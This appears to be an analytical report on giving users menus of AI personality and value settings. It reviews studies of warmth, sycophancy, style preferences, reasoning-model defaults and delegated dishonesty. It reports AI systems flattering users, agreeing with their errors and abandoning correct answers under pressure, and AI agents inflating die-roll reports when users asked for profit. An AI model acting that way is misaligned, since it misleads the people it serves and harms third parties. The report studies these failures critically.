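When a fixed shift pushed the smaller Llama towards security, the coherence of its replies fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28. A user would notice a breakdown that severe, but fading is harder to spot because each reply still reads well.

By default, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. The assistant's setting and the user pulled in opposite directions in 48 combinations of model, method and value pair. In 39 of these, the side that matched the model's default leaning prevailed on average. The setting opposed that leaning in 24 of the 48 combinations, so it can have prevailed in at most 9 of those 24. The scoring partly explains this result, because if the setting and the user had cancelled each other out, the model would have kept its default leaning, which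 would have counted as a win for the side that matched it.

A setting's effect could also fade considerably during a conversation, which the averages did not show. In one set of conversations, Qwen had an instruction to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. On a scale where zero means that neither value dominates, Qwen scored 2.10 in its first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second reply onward. The smaller Llama's score held steady in the same situation. A company that checked only the first reply would have concluded that the setting worked well in both models.

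The scores came from a program that estimates values from the model's activations. It was only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check it against human judgement. Real users may also push less steadily than Gemma did, or more persuasively. The study did not test warmth or candour either, but a user who picks Candid and then asks for reassurance is pushing the model away from its setting in much the same way. If the underlying model tends to agree with users, Candid is probably the style most likely to fade in the conversations where she most needs it.

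### What a label for "more warmth" could say

On the present evidence, an honest label for ChatGPT's setting might read:

> Replies will sound kinder and more encouraging. They may also be less accurate, especially if you are upset or have already said what you think the answer is. In tests on older models, training for warmth added about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions. Instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. OpenAI has not published error rates for this setting.

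The label uses "may" because researchers still disagree about how much of the loss comes from warmth, and because the effect of an instruction varies greatly between models. It omits any claim that capabilities stay the same, since a model can pass the standard tests and still agree with a user's mistakes.

OpenAI could replace the "may" with a number fairly easily. The researchers behind *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) wrote instructions that made GPT-5.4-mini more objective or more sycophantic, and ran published tests to see whether each version behaved as intended before they let participants talk to it. OpenAI could do the same for More, Default and Less. The four tests in Ibrahim and colleagues' study contain 1,625 questions. If ChatGPT got about 20% of them wrong, the margin of error for the difference between two settings would be roughly

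1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,625) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points either way.

That is precise enough to detect an increase of 7 points, but not one of 1 or 2 points. The questions would have to include some from users who are sad or mistaken and some from late in a long conversation, because the settings in these studies went wrong under those conditions.

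## Experiments in which people choose how an AI behaves

Users might still choose badly even if a label accurately describes what a setting does. Few researchers have let people choose how an AI behaves and recorded their choices. More often, researchers assign people a style and ask how they liked it, but these ratings are only a rough guide to what people would have chosen.

### Agreement, neutrality or challenge

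*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In it, 500 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice about, then had a short conversation with each of three AIs, labelled only as Models A, B and C. The sycophantic AI supported the user's view, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone.

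When asked which AI they would most like to continue talking to, 273 people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 167 expected if people had picked at random. The paper's test statistic (a chi-squared of 103.35) implies that the rest split 125 to 102 between the other two AIs, but not which of the two was more popular. Neither the AI people tried first nor the topic they discussed affected their choice.

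People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

In a separate experiment by the same team, 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They said emotional support and validation mattered much less from an AI than from someone close to them, but practical advice mattered about equally from both. Many of the 273 may therefore have chosen an AI for something that people say they mainly want from friends. Their choices seem to match those stated values poorly, but the two experiments used different people, and people may not discover that they like feeling understood by an AI until it happens.

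### Three weeks with an assigned style

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm in those cases.

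By the end, people with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic AI's users spent as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on the same scale, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral AI.

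The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat it as exploratory, so the trial should be repeated before a company relies on this result. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility, their emotional well-being or how well they felt others understood them.

The two experiments suggest, but don't prove, that people choose against their own interest. Most people preferred the sycophantic AI, which left its users slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but the experiments measured preferences and effects in different people. The loss of 0.19 points is an average over everyone assigned to the sycophantic AI. If it fell entirely on the 45% or so who would not have chosen that AI, each of them would lose about 0.42 points and the people who wanted it would lose nothing. The data fit equally well with all the harm falling on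 the people who would have chosen it.

The 500 choosers also had no information about how three weeks with each AI might affect them. Some may have been like Ruth, who would have made the same choice after learning the drawbacks, and others like Carol, who would not. To separate them, researchers could tell a random half of participants about the drawbacks, ask everyone to choose, and then assign the AIs at random, regardless of what people chose. They could then compare the effects on people who got the AI they wanted and people who did not.

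Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that style options alone are unlikely to protect users, because offering a choice "does not reduce preferences for sycophancy". The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it had no comparison group without a choice. The AIs also had no labels, so the experiment was more like a blind tasting than a menu.

### Sliders with labels

People may choose differently when they can read a setting's name. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders, each from 1 to 5, for traits such as decency, engagement and subservience. Each person had three conversations, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team. They set all eight sliders at the start of each conversation and could change one slider after each exchange.

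Most people ended up with a chatbot that was high in "serviceability", meaning helpfulness. Subservience averaged below 3.5 in all of the most common final profiles. This seems to conflict with the popularity of the sycophantic AI, but "subservience" is an unflattering word, and more people might have raised the same slider if it had been labelled "supportiveness". A company could steer people's choices through the labels alone.

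In conversations about the nightmare, 63% of participants moved sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot, often starting high and then lowering them. In conversations about the team, 48% hardly changed anything. Many people apparently need to see a setting in use before they know whether they want it, which is an argument for letting users try a style before it applies to every chat.

Participants rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85 out of 5, higher than the 3.57 they had given automated systems in general. This doesn't show that the sliders increased trust, because the two questions were about different things and nobody used a version with a fixed personality. Although participants could already adjust the chatbot's personality with the sliders, seven suggested adding preset personalities.

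### A cost that users don't notice

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The researchers told a sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as justified and another version to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

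Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The two groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often. If users can't tell that an AI is flattering them, trying it out won't show them what they are giving up.

The later version of the study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

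Some of this difference may come from the comparison AI, which challenged users by treating them as being in the wrong and may itself have pushed them to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. A user who switches from an agreeable AI to a neutral one may therefore gain less than Cheng and colleagues' results imply.

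### Why an objective style is less popular

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or ordinary (no special instructions). Each person discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard.

The objective version had instructions to remain respectful and not to disagree unnecessarily, but people rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26).

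The objective version was the most reliable in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. By the end, it was right on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants never saw this test and their own questions were matters of opinion, so they didn't knowingly prefer errors. The instructions changed how the AI expressed itself as well as how much it agreed, so a tactful objective version might have been more popular.

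In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so people had little reason to put up with a less pleasant assistant for this task.

Participants rated both sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already fairly sycophantic. The ordinary version agreed with users 72% of the time on a test where a neutral model would agree about half the time. In Cheng and colleagues' research, the sycophantic AI also endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Many of the 273 people who chose the sycophantic AI may therefore have picked something close to what they already used. If so, a menu with an ordinary model as its default starts people near the sycophantic end of the range.

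### Models tuned to a person's own preferences

A company could also learn each user's preferences and adjust the AI to match. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer the result in a blind comparison. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated AI replies in an earlier study. Two years later, they returned to talk with four unlabelled versions of Llama about four subjects, including a controversial topic and their emotional well-being.

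| Version | What it used | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the generic version (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | Everyone's past ratings, with extra weight on the user's own | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| Tuned on the group | Everyone's past ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Generic | No added preference data | 22.0% | |
| Prompted | A written description of the user | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

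People preferred the version tuned to them over the version tuned on the whole group, but only by about 1.5 points. This weakens the argument that people need different AIs because their tastes differ, but doesn't refute it. The personal tuning relied on an average of about 45 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes, and the ratings came from conversations with very short replies.

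The tuned models had learned, in part, to flatter people. When another AI scored the replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, the two tuned versions averaged half a point higher than the other two. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.25 points higher. By that estimate, sycophancy explains about 1 of the 7 points by which the tuned versions beat the others. Specific, concrete answers explain about 2 points. People also favoured longer replies, and the tuned models wrote longer ones.

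The prompted version most resembles the written instructions in Claude and Gemini. It averaged 52 out of 100 among participants whose version used only facts such as age and employment, and 59 among those whose version also used a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. The generic version must also have averaged about 59, so prompting with the summary neither helped nor hurt compared with the generic version. Larger commercial models probably make better use of such descriptions than the Llama models in this experiment.

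Kirk and colleagues also found that a single choice is an unreliable measure of what someone wants. Participants ranked and rated the same four conversations, and their top choices matched only 69% of the time. The 54.6% in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment came from one choice per person, after three exchanges with each AI. That figure is a reasonable estimate for the group but a poor guide to what any one user would want for months.

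Participants rated methods that ask people what they want as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer it, for instance from chat history or psychological traits (53). People seem to like having a say, even though tuning brought only small gains.

### Choosing how honest an agent is

Users also have AI agents act for them, and may be able to choose how honestly those agents behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was always 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

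In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those assigned a program could instruct it in one of three ways. Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. The results were similar in both studies. The Study 2 percentages for the three programs include only the people who used one.

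| How people reported | Honest, about | Would be honest if they picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% | Almost none |
| Picked one of three sets of training examples | 50% | 33% |
| Turned a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine to lie. Someone who cheats by writing a rule has to spell out something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", while someone using a dial can ask for profit and leave the method to the program.

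The rates expected from random picking suggest another possible explanation. The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted only the accuracy end as honest. They classed the five middle positions as partial cheating and the profit end as full cheating. Someone who set the dial one notch from accuracy counted as dishonest, even though they gained only about 4 cents if the notches were evenly spaced. People who are unsure about a scale often choose near the middle, and the researchers counted every middle position as cheating.

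The researchers say their main findings held when they analysed the actual numbers reported instead of the three categories, which addresses the objection that they treated small and large cheats alike. People may still have chosen a middle position simply because it was in the middle, since the program inflated the reports of anyone who chose one, whatever their reason. With evenly spaced notches, the exact middle would pay about 47 or 48 cents instead of 35.

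The share of people who chose the profit end of the dial is more informative, because a pull to the middle can't explain that choice. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, between a third and a half cheated fully with the dial. This could refer to all dial users or only to the dishonest ones, so the true share of all users is between 28% and 50%. If people picked at random, only 14% would choose that end.

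That leaves roughly 35% to 57% in the middle positions. Even if all of them had meant to be honest, no more than about 72% of dial users would have been honest, compared with 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves. A tendency to choose middle positions could therefore explain at most 57 points of the 80-point drop in honesty. The real figure is probably much lower, because some people in the middle surely wanted a little extra money.

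The results were similar when the researchers labelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", so confusion about the word "accuracy" doesn't seem to be the cause. The comparison between the dial and the training examples is unfair, though, because six of the seven dial positions were dishonest but only two of the three sets of examples were. A dial with three positions would better test whether vagueness itself encourages cheating.

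Written instructions led to less cheating than the dial. When 390 people told an AI or a human agent in their own words how to report the rolls, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as with the rules. Unlike the dial, a text box may make people face what they are asking for. However, clear information doesn't guarantee honesty. In another experiment, people who saw each agent's past reports before choosing preferred the dishonest agents.

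The usual measure of a good choice, whether it is informed and matches the person's values, would miss this problem. A person who wants the money, understands the dial and sets it to profit meets that standard, even though whoever pays her bears the loss.

### Ethics settings for self-driving cars

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor discuss a similar choice for self-driving cars, in which people would use a control to set how much the car prioritises its passengers' lives over other people's.

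*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports the best-known surveys on what people would choose. Participants generally approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. If each owner chose separately, the roads could fill with cars that most owners would not want other people to have. The questions were hypothetical and concerned very rare accidents, so the answers are a weak guide to what drivers would do with a real control.

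For *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch ran experiments in which participants had to weigh their own comfort against the good of the environment. Participants acted more cooperatively when programming a car in advance than when making the decision as the driver. The researchers attribute this to the immediate reward being less prominent when people program a machine.

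That seems to conflict with the die-roll studies, in which even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves. But the tasks differed. A selfish choice in the car experiments left other people worse off in a way participants could easily picture, while in the die-roll studies it cost the researchers a few cents. Together, the studies suggest that setting a machine's behaviour in advance can make people either more or less considerate, so a company would have to test its own control to find out which effect it has.

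### An Option Grid for agreeable, neutral and challenging

The table below presents the choice of style in the format of a medical Option Grid, using only results from the experiments in this section. A blank cell means that no answer can be found in those results.

| | Agreeable | Neutral | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people preferred it after trying all three? | 273 of 500 | 102 or 125 of 500 | 102 or 125 of 500 |
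| Will I feel understood? | More than with the other two | Less than with agreeable | Less than with agreeable |
| Will it seem respectful? | 4.5 out of 5 | | 3.7 out of 5 |
| How satisfied will I be with my social interactions after three weeks? | 5.51 out of 7 | 5.70 out of 7 | |
| Will I apologise after a quarrel? | 50 in 100 people apologised or admitted fault | | 75 in 100 people apologised or admitted fault |
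| Will it give the right answer if I keep arguing for a wrong one? | 9 to 45 times in 100 | | 82 times in 100 |
| Will it help me write a better email? | About the same as challenging | | About the same as agreeable |
| How often will it miss a serious flaw in my plan? | | | |
| Will I regret choosing it? | | | |

The challenging column is less reliable than it appears because it combines results from three different AIs. The figures for respect, right answers and emails come from the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini, which was meant to disagree only when it had a reason. The figure for apologies comes from the much harsher approach in Cheng and colleagues' research. A user who chose "challenging" based on this table might not get all of these effects from one assistant.

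A designer should probably leave out the first row, even though it is the most complete. Users may take the popular option as a recommendation, much as they do with a default, but popularity is a poor guide to which style suits them.

The neutral column is mostly empty, although neutral may be the best compromise for many people. The row about flaws is empty, and it matters most to someone like the user who wants to leave her job and open a café. Researchers could fill that row fairly easily by writing a hundred plans, each with one serious flaw, presenting them to the same model in all three styles, and counting how often it fails to mention the flaw.

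## How people use the settings of AI products

Most users of ordinary AI products seem to ignore the settings, whereas participants in experiments on AI styles had to choose a style. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 74.8% said they did not typically change its tone, for instance to make it friendlier or more cynical.

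The other 25.2% includes people who were unsure, so at most about a quarter of these regular users change the tone. The share in the whole population is probably lower, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 89% of their sample rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Some who said yes may have meant that they type "be more formal" into a chat, which doesn't involve a menu.

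The survey report doesn't identify which users change the tone, although someone could work it out from the public, anonymised data. In the survey, 31% of regular users said they turn to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. If they change the tone about as often as other regular users do, most of them get the default amount of sympathy and candour.

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) asked people who had customised an AI why they had done so and which traits they had emphasised. It didn't include people who leave the settings alone, so it can't show how the two groups differ.

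### Custom instructions, memory and GPT-4o

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon don't appear to have published how many people pick a style, write custom instructions or switch off memory. Independent researchers collected some of this data for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025). They asked 400 ChatGPT users to open their settings, say whether they had known about the memory feature and paste in any custom instructions. The paper doesn't report how many users gave each answer, because it is about how personalisation changes a chatbot's replies.

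A count of custom instruction and memory users from the raw data would probably be too high. The survey, which also covered 400 Gemini users, invited people who wanted custom instructions but had none to write some on the spot before pasting them in. It also told everyone to make sure memory was on. About half the people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account.

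ChatGPT's memory is on unless the user turns it off, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). People who leave it on rarely tell it what to remember. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% were made because the user directly asked. ChatGPT made the rest without a direct request, although OpenAI's help page at the time assured users that they controlled what it remembered. Since a saved memory can override a chosen style, some users' assistants may be behaving in ways the users didn't choose.

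The share of users who chose GPT-4o is the closest thing to a usage figure for a value trade-off. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

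That figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers had the model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), but OpenAI's percentage appears to cover all users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. A subscriber who used GPT-4o once a week would also be counted on only one day in seven.

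Even 2% is a small share after such a loud protest. One reason may be that OpenAI had moved the default closer to what they wanted. OpenAI says the protesters' feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some people who missed GPT-4o may no longer have needed to select it. Others cared enough to keep choosing it every day for months. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

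### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

The best-known usage figures are about *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They are slower than ordinary models but usually better at hard questions. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to find it in a list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that list a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 came with a *router*, software that assesses each question and sends it to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

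A few days after the launch, Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the figures on his blog, took them as a sign that few people had used the old list to upgrade from GPT-4o.

The rise in the use of reasoning models resembles a default effect. Plus subscribers had already been paying for access to these models, but only 7% used one on a typical day. Use more than tripled once the software chose the model for them, presumably because choosing had taken effort and many people didn't know which model they needed.

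Several other things changed in the same few days, though:

- GPT-5 was a new model with a great deal of publicity, so some people probably tried its reasoning version out of curiosity.
- OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users, including free ones, which may have widened access to reasoning as well as making it automatic.
- Paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests at first fell sharply and later rose to 3,000 messages a week, according to The Decoder. The cut would have reduced use and the increase would have raised it.

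Altman also didn't separate people whose questions the router had sent to a reasoning model from those who had selected one themselves, which Plus subscribers could still do. He counted people rather than questions, so a free user would count if the router sent just one of her twenty questions to a reasoning model, even if she noticed only a longer wait. We therefore can't say how much of the 17-point rise among Plus subscribers came from the default. It seems reasonable to guess that most of it did, since publicity alone rarely triples the use of something people already have.

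The figures are harder to apply to a setting such as candour. They concern how much effort the model puts into an answer. Nearly everybody wants a correct answer, and the main thing a user gives up for it is time. A user who accepts a slower answer might not accept an assistant that contradicts her. Fewer people might keep a candour default they disliked, because they may feel more strongly about being contradicted than about waiting. But more might keep it if they find it harder to tell what the setting is doing.

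### When OpenAI changed the default back

Four months later, OpenAI reversed the change for most users. From 11 December 2025, free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning could take minutes. The router had also been expensive. OpenAI said it made the change because free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

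The reversal could have been a better test of the default than the launch was, because people could still use reasoning but had to ask for it. If the default had caused the rise among free users, their daily use of reasoning should have fallen from 7% back towards 1%. OpenAI has not published the figure for use after the reversal. GPT-5.2, a new model released the same month, could also have affected it.

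OpenAI has since changed its controls again. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), it announced a Think button for free users and a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set how much thought goes into each answer. OpenAI says there that a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but not how many had used the earlier versions of these controls.

People who do change a setting may not get what they chose. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two levels, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the change also shortened a third level, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI corrected this on 4 February. For more than three weeks, usage data would have shown Extended users as choosing extra thinking time when they were getting less than before.

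### What people say they want

People ask for much more control than they seem to use. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about the system prompts that companies write for their models. After seeing real examples, participants picked from ten options the kind of influence they would like.

| What participants wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| To set the prompt according to their preferences, without writing it from scratch | 20.2% |
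| To choose between presets | 14.7% |
| To have the prompt adapt to them automatically | 13.8% |
| To edit the prompt without restriction | 8.3% |
| Some other kind of influence | 21.9% |
| No influence, but information on how the prompt is designed | 8.3% |
| No influence | 12.8% |

In total, 78.9% wanted some influence, but they disagreed about what kind. About 35% wanted to set preferences or choose presets, which is roughly what ChatGPT's menu offers. Few wanted full control, which a blank text box comes closest to giving. One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" because they couldn't predict what their changes would do to its answers. With 109 people, the margin of error on a figure of 20% is about 8 points either way, so the order of the first three options could easily differ in another sample.

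The survey may also have made participants want more control. Before this question, they had considered the risks of system prompts, including bias and restricted user control, and the arguments for and against keeping the prompts secret. People who have just been thinking about what a company might be hiding are more likely to want a say in it.

Asked when they would like to influence the AI, 47% of respondents chose a settings page they could open at any time, 38% chose their first use of the product, 36% the start of a session and 35% the start of a chat (they could pick several). These answers favour a permanent menu over asking new users to choose a style before their first chat, but neither option had a majority.

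Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes how important it was to be able to set up an AI system in advance according to their interests. The median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a wide spread. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Drzyzga asked about twelve features, including explanations of the data used and a way back to the original settings, and ten of them had a median of 4. People tend to rate most desirable things as fairly important when they consider them one at a time, without having to give anything up. The questions were also about recommender systems, and Drzyzga first presented the results in 2023, so the students were not describing today's chatbots.

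In Neumann and colleagues' study, 79% of participants wanted influence, while at most 25% of regular users in the British survey change the tone. Part of this apparent gap between wishes and use comes from comparing different people and different questions. The 79% includes participants who wanted the prompt to adapt automatically, which would require no action from them. People can also sensibly want a control they seldom use. Several of Neumann and colleagues' participants cared about system prompts mainly when the stakes were high, as with legal or medical advice, or when the AI had refused a harmless request.

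But some of the gap between wanting controls and using them is probably real, because controls take work. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed regular users of AI research tools, who wanted to control every step, from the search for papers to the writing. Yet fewer than half wanted to answer follow-up questions, which some of these tools rely on for user control. Similarly, many patients who accept a medical decision aid never open it.

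Better controls might narrow the gap. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues designed eight personality sliders, and participants who tried them asked for a way to move several at once and see a summary of the result, such as "Blunt Expert". One complained that moving a slider by a notch or two didn't always make a noticeable difference, and users who see no effect from changing one setting have little reason to try another.

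A single control can also combine things that people want to set separately. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches the screen, listens to the user and can offer help without being asked. Sixteen people used it, looked at why it had spoken or stayed silent, and then adjusted it. Some let it keep seeing and hearing everything but told it to ask before helping, or to stay quiet. They could not have made that choice with a slider running from "less proactive" to "more proactive". The study was small and the researchers led participants through the settings, so we can't tell from it how many people would have found them alone.

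### How much a menu can matter

If few people use a menu, it can't do much good overall, even if those people choose well. Suppose that the default suits a share *d* of users, that a share *u* use the menu, and that a share *a* of those end up with a style that suits them. Everyone else keeps the default. The share of all users who are well matched is then

(1 − u) × d + u × a

If the default suits 50% of users, 10% use the menu, and 70% of those end up well matched, then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52% of all users are well matched. That is 2 more people in every 100 than with the default alone. In the next table, the default still suits 50% and the other two percentages vary.

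| Share who use the menu | 40% of them end up well matched | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Adding a menu changes the share of users with a suitable setting by *u* × (*a* − *d*), where *u* is the share who use the menu, *a* is the share of menu users who choose a suitable setting, and *d* is the share the default suits. The menu therefore does harm when its users are less likely to choose a suitable setting than the default is to suit them. For example, if the default suits 80% of users and menu users choose correctly 70% of the time, the share with a suitable setting falls to 79% when one in ten people uses the menu, and falls further as more people use it. This is a reason not to treat high uptake as a success in itself.

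When few people use the menu, improving the default achieves more than improving the menu. If the default suits 50% of users, and 10% use the menu and all choose perfectly, 55% end up with settings that suit them. A company could do better with no menu by finding a default that suits 56%. If 25% used the menu, the highest share consistent with the British survey, perfect choices would bring the total to 62.5%.

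All of this assumes that the default would have suited the same share of menu users as of everyone else, which may well be wrong. People who are happy with the default have less reason to open the menu, and the subscribers who kept choosing GPT-4o were unhappy with it. Suppose the default suits 50% of all users but only 20% of the 10% who use the menu. In every 100 users, the menu then raises the number of well-matched people among those 10 from 2 to 7, so the total rises to 55% instead of 52%. If menu users are instead mostly curious people whom the default already suited, say 8 of the 10, the total falls to 49%. The menu's effect therefore depends on whether its users do better than they would have done with the default, which nobody has measured for an AI product.

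The formula also counts every user equally, so a menu that helps 2 people in 100 appears to have little benefit, even though those two may care far more about the assistant's manner than the other 98. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 20 million people.

### What a kept default can mean

A company's records would show the same setting for a user who has tried all seven of ChatGPT's styles and likes Default best, a user who assumes OpenAI picked the best one for her, and a user who doesn't know the menu exists. They would also show that setting for a user who dislikes Default, but not enough to look for the settings menu.

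These explanations call for different responses. Users who don't know about the menu need to be told about it, while satisfied users need nothing. Trusting the default is reasonable only if the company chose it with users in mind, and OpenAI had other considerations when it took the router away from free users. OpenAI could truthfully say that people came back more often when answers were quick, but many of them may never have compared a quick and a slow answer to the same question, so their behaviour is at least as clear a sign of impatience as of preference.

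A company could separate the explanations with fairly simple experiments. It could tell a random half of its users about the menu and see how many more of them open it, which would show how much not knowing about the menu matters. It could also give new users a random starting style. If people who start with Candid keep it as often as people who start with Friendly keep theirs, keeping a style is poor evidence that it suits them. Telling some of these users that the company picked their style at random would test whether people keep a starting style because they trust it as advice. OpenAI already uses "ongoing experiments" to set the default thinking time, so it has the means to run these too.
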